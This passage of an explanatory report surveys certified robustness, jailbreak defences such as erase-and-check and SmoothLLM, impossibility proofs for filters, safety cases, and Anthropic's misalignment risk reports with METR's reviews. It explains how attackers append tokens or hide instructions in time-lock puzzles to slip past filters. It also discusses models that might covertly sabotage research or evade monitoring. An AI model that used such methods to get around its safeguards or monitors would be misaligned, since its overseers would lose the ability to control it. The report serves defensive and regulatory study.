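The distance moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under it to the left, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5, *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof works because moving the picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same small amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues assumed nothing about the classifier except its vote shares and worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from a given move. That classifier has a flat boundary between labels, at right angles to the move. In the example, moving the picture by 0.5 can reduce a 99 percent vote to 91 percent at worst. The vote cannot fall to 50 percent, where the answer could change,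 until the picture has moved by 1.16.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the defender estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate was wrong. The certified radius grows very slowly with more copies. If all 100,000 get the same label, the defender can certify a radius of about 4σ, but certifying 8σ would take about 10¹⁶ copies.

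They tested the method on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories:

| Certified radius | Correct, with a guarantee to that radius | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These distances are small. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could change 1,000 brightness values by about 9 steps each on the usual 255-step scale, or every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture by less than one step.

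Within the radius, the guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented. Adaptive attackers broke many published defences that had no such guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to the picture that the defender certified, and turning that picture on its side can change its pixel values by far more than the radius. The certificate also shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is correct, so a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a billboard can be certified to keep making that mistake within the radius.

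The measure of distance is an even bigger obstacle for language models. Rewording a harmful request can change nearly every character without changing the meaning, while an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse it.

### Attempts to certify language models

Smoothing does not carry over directly to text, because a model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that adding bell-curve noise to a token has no clear meaning. Researchers have instead deleted parts of the prompt or changed characters at random.

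*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defence against attacks that append apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Such attacks had worked on several chatbots. The defender removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit such as 20, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of these versions or the full prompt, the system treats the prompt as harmful. With a limit of 20, if the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions must be the original request, so the system will catch the attack if the filter recognises that request as harmful.

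With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method had a certified detection rate of 92 percent on a set of harmful prompts, and it correctly passed 97 percent of safe ones. The 92 percent is the filter's score on the plain requests, and the proof guarantees that adding an ending of up to 20 tokens cannot lower it. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the attacker rewords the request and the filter misses the new version. Wrongly flagging 3 percent of safe prompts could also mean 30 million false alarms a day for a service with a billion daily queries.

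Covering more kinds of attack quickly becomes impractical. For a prompt of 100 tokens that may include up to 20 added by the attacker, the filter needs 21 checks if the added tokens are all at the end. It needs about 1,800 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 5 × 10²⁰ if they may be scattered. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens and included this case mainly to show how far the method could be extended.

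SmoothLLM, another defence, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attacker's added text always stops working once at least *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. Attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate did not drop to zero. Two of the fitted curves level off at 1.3 and 4.3 percent.

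They replaced "always" with a probability. In their worked example, a company accepts that an attack may still succeed 5 percent of the time after at least six changes to the added text, and wants the whole defence to work at least 95 percent of the time. About ten copies of each prompt are enough to meet that target.

This assumption is more realistic, but the certificate now depends on measurements of known attacks. If the 5 percent is an average over many attacks, one attack in twenty could survive nearly every change, and a majority vote would not stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes, and they warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other attacks and models. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general analysis of smoothing defences and a version that works with closed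 models, which a defender can query but not inspect.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

All these certificates concern the relation between a model's input and output. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Bengio and Russell, two of the Ditchley conveners, want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that engineering became safe through theory as well as testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but once engineers understood structures better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

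A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier may check each output instead of the network that produced it.

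For a driverless car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would describe the roads, the weather, the car's parts and the behaviour of other road users. Monitors would check during each journey that the model's assumptions still held. If they did not, a backup system with a smaller set of core safety rules would take over. This resembles the run-time checks in the Venice framework.

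Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and put automated red-teaming that adapts to a system's responses at level 4. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered.

### What critics doubt

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model for a system that deals with people, markets or living organisms. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can represent uncertainty. A self-driving car's model, for example, need not predict what a pedestrian will do if it lists everything the pedestrian might do and the verifier checks that the car is safe in every case. This keeps the proof valid but may make the system useless, because a car that must allow for anyone stepping out at any moment can hardly move.

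They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, an AI that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million, this bound is 99 percent for 10,000 steps but only 37 percent for a million. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is that low takes about three million independent checks against reality without an error. So the guarantee still depends on large tests, though of the model instead of the AI.

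Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that accurate world models are possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself be able to predict the world. This is not very reassuring, since the AI's knowledge may be in a form that nobody can audit, and they accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit world model at least lets others check them.

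Defining harm may be even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. An easily measured substitute for harm may work until a capable AI optimises for it and finds outputs that satisfy the definition but not its purpose. Some supporters accept that the approach does not suit chatbots and recommend it for problems such as managing power grids.

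Critics also object that proofs are often about code, when people care about consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one near-term project, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers might prove that its software rejects every sequence on a list, but the proof would not show that the list was complete. It also would not cover tampering with the machine unless the mathematical model behind it included the machine's physical parts. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Even so, such a synthesiser would be much safer than one that makes whatever a customer orders.

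Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative". They prefer to surround AI with simpler guards that engineers can understand and assure by conventional means. The two approaches overlap, since each can put a checkable component between an untrusted AI and the world. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many guards need AI themselves. For example, a guard that stops a car from hitting other vehicles has to locate them, and it usually relies on machine learning to do so.

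### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification, or proving that a program meets a precise specification, used to require so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work, and AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to examine thoroughly.

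Proofs that are easy to produce help most where the specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C, an old programming language, into Rust, which prevents many common security flaws. The specification is that the new program should do what the old one did, without certain kinds of vulnerability. The world model is also fairly small, consisting of the inputs the program may receive and the things an attacker can do. An AI could write both the translation and the proof, and a company could replace a great deal of vulnerable software this way. That would reduce the harm done by AI-assisted hackers even if the models they used were no harder to jailbreak.

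Another of their examples is an AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model includes "a model of the human body", covering physiology, disease and outside influences. A faster theorem prover would help little, because nobody has a complete and accurate description of the body to base a proof on.

AI can help with specifications too, for instance by suggesting them, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different results. But a proof checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what people want. Someone has to judge that, and a mistake could become more dangerous if people trust the resulting proof.

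Proofs about a network's internals may also continue to require a lot of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still for one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. These results concern the worst case, so a developer may still be able to verify a particular network, especially one designed to be verified.

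### Limits on filtering

Other researchers have proved that certain safeguards cannot work perfectly. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. It assumes the filter has much less computing power than the model, as is usual in practice because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

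Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic lock that is quick to make but takes a long computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that would determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

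The theorem establishes that there is *some* model for which every such filter fails. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof, giving it a special mode in which it opens puzzles. They admit that its behaviour may seem contrived, but argue that an outside filter ought to work for any model and that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. Two further theorems cover more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker, much like the undetectable backdoors that co-author Goldwasser had helped to devise.

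A similar result holds for filters that read a model's answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only where harm is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan whose bad effects appear years later, so it does not cover a familiar bomb recipe, which a filter can easily recognise as harmful.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version Ball, Gluch and colleagues published in 2026, concludes that auditors should have access to a model's internals. That is sensible, because both theorems concern filters that work from outside the model. They are consistent with the success of Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's activations, but don't show that the probe is secure.

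For some policies, no filter can be perfect, even with unlimited computing power. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard, which blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one, exists only for a "decidable" policy. A policy is decidable if some program can always work out, in finite time, whether a given text breaks it. A perfect guard would itself be such a program, so none can exist for an undecidable policy.

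A guard can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, so that policy is decidable. A ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and delete the files if it finds one. To classify that program correctly, the guard would have to settle the conjecture, and no single method can settle every question of this kind. Any guard for an undecidable policy like this one misclassifies infinitely many texts, and if it blocks every dangerous program, it also blocks infinitely many harmless ones.

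Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem sets no minimum error rate and doesn't show that guardrails are ineffective. Any service that limits the length of its answers can produce only finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though no general method can construct one for every length limit. A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can also make them extremely rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden while keeping the rate of wrongly blocked permitted texts as low as desired.

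They recommend that any rule about a text's meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given attacker. Where perfect enforcement matters, they suggest controlling actions instead. A monitor that sees every action an agent takes, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. In AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, such a monitor could have enforced a rule against connecting to any computer outside the exercise. It could not perfectly enforce a rule against deceiving people, because it would have to judge what each message meant.

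Judging each answer separately also fails against attackers who split a harmful task into harmless parts. Partly for this reason, *LLM Censorship* (2023) concludes that developers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, which better machine learning alone will not solve.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body where Dalrymple worked when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, has paid for projects to test the approach. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that methods for quantifying AI safety were still being researched and were neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Their Singapore Consensus states that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about how those systems behave. That assessment doesn't come only from critics of the approach, since three co-authors of the 2024 proposal,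 Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, sit on the Consensus's steering committee.

Casper and Mindermann nevertheless want the research to continue, because it might eventually give AI the kind of quantitative safety limits that regulators expect for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The targets they list for formal proof are mostly conventional software: AI-written code, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and the measures that contain the model.

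## How is the evidence combined into an argument that a regulator can check?

No one can yet prove that a leading AI model is robust, so its developer has to rely on a mixture of tests, forecasts, red-team results and layered safeguards, none of which is enough alone. The developer has to argue from all of them together that the risk is acceptable, and a regulator has to be able to find the weak points in that argument. Engineers in other hazardous industries present this kind of argument in a safety case, which the Venice framework would also require for the most capable models.

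### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The practice has since spread to industries including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. The regulator sets a safety goal and the company must argue that its design meets it, so the regulator doesn't have to prescribe the design in detail. This flexibility is attractive for AI, where designs change faster than anyone could rewrite the rules.

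A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the maker of a chemistry assistant claims that the public cannot get a usable recipe for a poisonous gas from it. Its evidence is that ten hired attackers failed to get one in 400 hours. The maker has to explain why their failure supports the claim, perhaps because the attackers were at least as skilled as real ones, they faced the same safeguards as customers will, and the graders would have recognised a usable recipe. Each of those reasons is itself a claim that needs evidence, so a full case branches like a tree. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can work down the branches to the claim they don't believe.

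### An example for misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a tree for an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause harm on a large scale. The developer's top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths a year.

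Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. The second is that the risk on that route will stay below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place.

To support the claim about the route, experts write a set of harmful requests covering each stage of the route and keep the set hidden from the staff who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and with any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

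The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent, which is more informative than the time to a first jailbreak. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak after ten hours, the curve stays at zero for ten hours and then rises steeply. If every request needs a new jailbreak, the curve climbs slowly because the attacker has to spend more time on each one.

The curves are a cautious guide only if the red team is better at evading safeguards than the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of evading them, pay a bonus for succeeding, and drop those who do much worse than their peers. Red-teamers may look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets, as criminals can. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the model is released.

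The developer tests account bans separately, since constant bans would interrupt the search and make the results erratic. In the main test, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their record. To set the penalty, another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Some ways of doing that are illegal, so experts estimate how much those would help.

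The test's patching schedule also needs adjusting. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, while a real novice can use only a few answers a day because the rest of the work takes time. By the next day, the developer may have blocked the jailbreak. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

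### From hours to expected harm

A regulator told that attackers need 60 days to evade the safeguards still does not know whether 60 days is enough. To convert time into harm, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that would exist without it. For any situation, the expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success, taken over people who persist for different lengths of time. The added risk is the result with the guarded assistant minus the result with no assistant. (The paper's equation for the case with no assistant contains the success curve for the *unguarded*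 assistant, which appears to be a misprint. Anyone who used it as printed would conclude that releasing the guarded assistant makes the world safer.)

In an invented example, 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the assistant, 1 percent with the unguarded assistant and 0.15 percent with the guarded one. The expected numbers of successes a year are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.15. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every 20 years on average, while the unguarded one adds 0.9. If each success would kill 1,000 people, the guarded assistant adds 50 expected deaths a year and the unguarded one adds 900. A developer whose threshold is 100 added expected deaths a year could release the assistant only with its safeguards.

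The 0.15 percent comes from the red team's curves. The model treats safeguards purely as a delay:

*p*guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*unguarded(*r*/*Q*),

where *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is how many a person would make per day with nothing in the way, and *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading safeguards to get that many answers. Suppose everyone persists for 90 days and would make three requests a day. If each day's answers cost two days of evasion, 90 days of effort contain only 30 days of progress. The guarded chance of success after 90 days is then the unguarded chance after 30 days, which in this example is 0.15 percent.

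The formula can underestimate the risk when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took nearly all of a novice's time, the formula could put the guarded chance below the 0.1 percent that novices have without an assistant. Novices would instead give up on the assistant and carry on without it, so a developer should never use a figure below 0.1 percent.

The formula also makes measurements like AISI's less reassuring. An expert there took about seven hours to break the better defended of two models. A novice who could do the same once, and reuse the jailbreak for 90 days, would lose less than one day, so their chance of success would be close to the 1 percent they would have without safeguards. In this model, safeguards help much only if attackers have to repeat this work because the developer keeps patching jailbreaks and banning accounts. If a daily patch forced a new seven-hour search every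 day, an attempt would take roughly twice as long. Novices would probably be much slower than AISI's expert, but a developer who follows the example leaves out that extra delay to be cautious.

### Which numbers are measured

Most of the model's inputs are opinions.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team test, extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Separate red-team test, adjusted by experts |
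| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Expert estimate, using tests of the model's abilities |
| Useful requests per day | Expert estimate, using the same tests |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert estimate |
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| How long people persist | Expert estimate |
| Damage per success | Expert estimate |

The experts have little to check their estimates against, since successful attacks on this scale are fortunately very rare. Changing one number at a time in the invented example shows how much an error matters:

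| Change | Successes a year, no assistant | Successes a year, guarded assistant | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 300 attempts a year instead of 100 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Guarded chance is 0.2%, not 0.15% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Chance with no assistant is 0.14%, not 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The release itself raises attempts to 200 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

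An error in the number of attempts or the damage per success changes the estimated added risk proportionally. An error in either chance of success has a larger effect, because the added risk depends on the difference between two similar numbers. Here, raising the chance of success with safeguards in place by a third doubles the added risk.

It isn't always obvious which guess is cautious, because a pessimistic one can lower the risk attributed to the assistant. An expert who thinks novices are more dangerous than people suppose might raise their unassisted chance from 0.1 to 0.14 percent, which cuts that risk by four-fifths. A regulator should check this input especially carefully, since a developer could lower its own score by describing the world as more dangerous.

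In the last row, the expert estimates were right but an assumption was wrong. The model assumes that the number of attempts is the same with or without the assistant, but an assistant that makes a crime look easier could tempt more people to try it. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which fails if the first person to succeed publishes the method. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the numbers cautiously enough to compensate. They call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than having no model. They also worry that a developer that is cautious about every input may keep raising false alarms.

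That seems a fair defence, as long as nobody treats the output as a measurement. A regulator can usefully check whether the added risk stays below the threshold across the whole range of values that informed people consider plausible. In the example, with a threshold of 0.1 successes a year, it does not.

### Acting before the threshold

After release, many more people will look for jailbreaks than work on any red team, so the estimate can go out of date. The imaginary developer therefore commits to three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team searching for as long as the assistant is on the market. And if the estimate is rising toward the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

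To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing and making every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. A person with full access to the assistant still needs weeks or months to do the rest of the work, though people already halfway through an attempt benefit sooner.

The month is arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a harm that takes a few days or needs only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. The developer also has to find out about the jailbreak, and it may not if the few people who have it keep quiet.

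The evidence that the developer will act in time, and that the safeguards will stay on, is mostly the developer's own written policy, but safeguards have lapsed in practice. Anthropic did not notice at the time that its bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors for 11 months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery led the company to revise a past risk rating for the worse. Contractors are less likely than the public to be planning an attack, so the gap may have done no harm, but it lasted much longer than the one month allowed for a repair, or the three months before the simulated risk became unacceptable. A regulator could check this branch of the tree more easily than any other, by asking for logs that show when each safeguard was running.

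### Novices, and models that cannot help

The example covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It excludes trained scientists, organised groups and governments. The developer has to argue that the assistant adds no significant risk by helping these excluded actors, using experts' interpretation of tests of the model's abilities as evidence.

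The argument depends heavily on that claim, because even a few skilled attackers can matter. Suppose trained groups make two attempts a year, and the guarded assistant raises their chance of success from 10 to 12.5 percent. It then adds 0.05 successes a year, as much as it adds by helping all 100 novices. Skilled attackers may also be better at finding jailbreaks, so a developer could not reuse the same curves for them without recruiting a stronger red team.

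Google DeepMind distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguing that its safeguards have withstood testing. In the invented example, a developer making the first argument tries to show that the assistant barely helps even without safeguards, perhaps raising a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. The unguarded assistant would then add 0.02 successes a year. A developer making the second argument concedes that the unguarded assistant raises the chance to 1 percent and tries to show that the chance is much lower with safeguards.

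Inability is the better argument where it is available. It still holds if someone finds a universal jailbreak or steals the weights, and it can cover skilled attackers if the tests are hard enough. But testers can fail to bring out an ability that a model has, and the argument stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues start with an assistant for which it no longer works, because tests show that the assistant could give meaningful help.

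### What safety engineers object to

People who work on safety assurance for aircraft and reactors would find much of this familiar, but some of them doubt that it is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby require a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, as well as tests. In the misuse example, the red team's results show how long certain attackers took, but the tree contains no explanation of what makes the model refuse or why an untried attack should also fail.

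Since nobody yet understands machine learning that well, Bloomfield and Rushby would base the case mainly on simpler guards around the model. One such guard would be a rule that each verified customer gets at most three answers a day on a sensitive subject. Engineers could check the counting program completely, but deciding which questions are sensitive would still take a classifier, and the identity check could be fooled. Their objection limits how much confidence the misuse case deserves. Red-team curves can still support a claim that novices are likely to lose a lot of time, but not a claim that failures are as rare as in aviation.

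Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, say AI developers start writing the case too late. In most published proposals, the case addresses whether a finished model is safe to release. In aerospace, they argue, a design is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to begin the case before training, when it can still influence what they build, and maintain it until they retire the system. A developer could then record why it removed weapons research from the training data, or why it rejected a better-performing design whose reasoning people could not read.

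This criticism is partly unfair to the misuse example, in which testing continues throughout deployment, though the example does begin with a finished assistant and add safeguards to it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a suggestion from AISI researchers that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter mainly for less capable models. They think that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more it matters that a safe organisation runs it. Anthropic's 11-month gap supports their view because it was an organisational failure.

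They also complain that arguments are missing. One published template for showing that a model cannot carry out new kinds of cyberattack puts test results directly under the claim, with no explanation of why they are sufficient. The misuse example has a similar weakness, since the only evidence at four points in its tree is the phrase "expert assessment". That is understandable in a sketch for an imaginary company, but a regulator reading a real case would need to know who the experts were, what they had seen and how much they disagreed.

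Feakins and colleagues argue that without techniques like these, AI developers cannot appeal to the record of safety cases in other industries, because they would have adopted the name but not the methods. The result could be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related criticism, that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. A good safety case does this, but a company that wants to release a model has a motive to collect evidence that supports release, and drawing the argument as a tree doesn't remove that motive. Someone outside the company therefore has to look for evidence that the model is unsafe.

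### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has come closer to testing this in practice than the imaginary developer has. In October 2025 it published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic followed it with reports for February and August 2026. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons.

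Its section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended, has the form of a safety case. It concerns models that have powerful access inside an organisation and might tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by sabotaging safety research. This risk relates more to rare failures than to malicious users. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that would appear across many kinds of input from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only on particular inputs, so ordinary tests could easily miss it.

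Eight numbered claims support the conclusion. Several depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. If that is right, finding no alarming evidence is reassuring. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is severely misaligned. A clean result reduces that suspicion to about 1 percent if the company's tests would expose such a model 90 percent of the time, but only to about 8 percent if they would expose it 20 percent of the time.

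Anthropic also argues that it would probably stop a misaligned model in time, because the model would need several attempts to cause serious harm, many of them would happen where the company monitors its agents, and staff would probably detect at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of detection, ten attempts would all go undetected about 3 percent of the time. But the attempts may not be independent, since a model working where nobody is watching could make all ten unobserved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

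To its credit, the company changed its conclusion when the evidence changed, raising its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The company also published a list of ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

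### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk as of July 2026 was low, but their reasons differed from Anthropic's. They relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. In Google DeepMind's terms, this is an argument from inability, which will weaken as models become more capable.

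Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is more serious than disagreement about the rating, because a company with such methods might publish the same reassuring conclusion about a dangerous model. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

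Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the facts behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but kept its conclusions.

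METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

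In both reviews, METR believed the conclusion but not the argument for it. That may be good enough for the practical decision about those models, but it falls short as a demonstration. A safety case should allow someone with no other reason to believe the conclusion to reach it from the evidence presented.

More access made a difference to the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data with METR. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had reached the company's early-warning threshold, which was a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic had concluded, with less confidence than before, that they had not. A regulator that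 attached legal duties to such a threshold would need access to the same data, because a company that believed its models were below the threshold would see no reason to start carrying out those duties.

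## Does any government require such a demonstration today?

As of early December 2026, no government requires a developer to show before release that an advanced model withstands both malicious users and rare failures. The rules in force mostly require developers to test their models, describe the risks and report serious incidents. METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic chose to share them, and no law made the release of Anthropic's models depend on METR's verdict.

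### The European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act closely resembles the Ditchley sentence. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand errors and faults as well as outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The provider must have the system assessed before selling it, and can do the assessment itself for most stand-alone systems. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

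Nobody has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because it is very capable.

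Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs), as the law firm Steptoe explains. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

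The EU AI Act covers rare failures only if their effects are large enough. The definition of systemic risk in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health and significant effects that come from a model's reach. A regulator might well treat 1,000 fatal answers a day from a widely used model as a systemic risk, but the Act does not specify what rate would be low enough.

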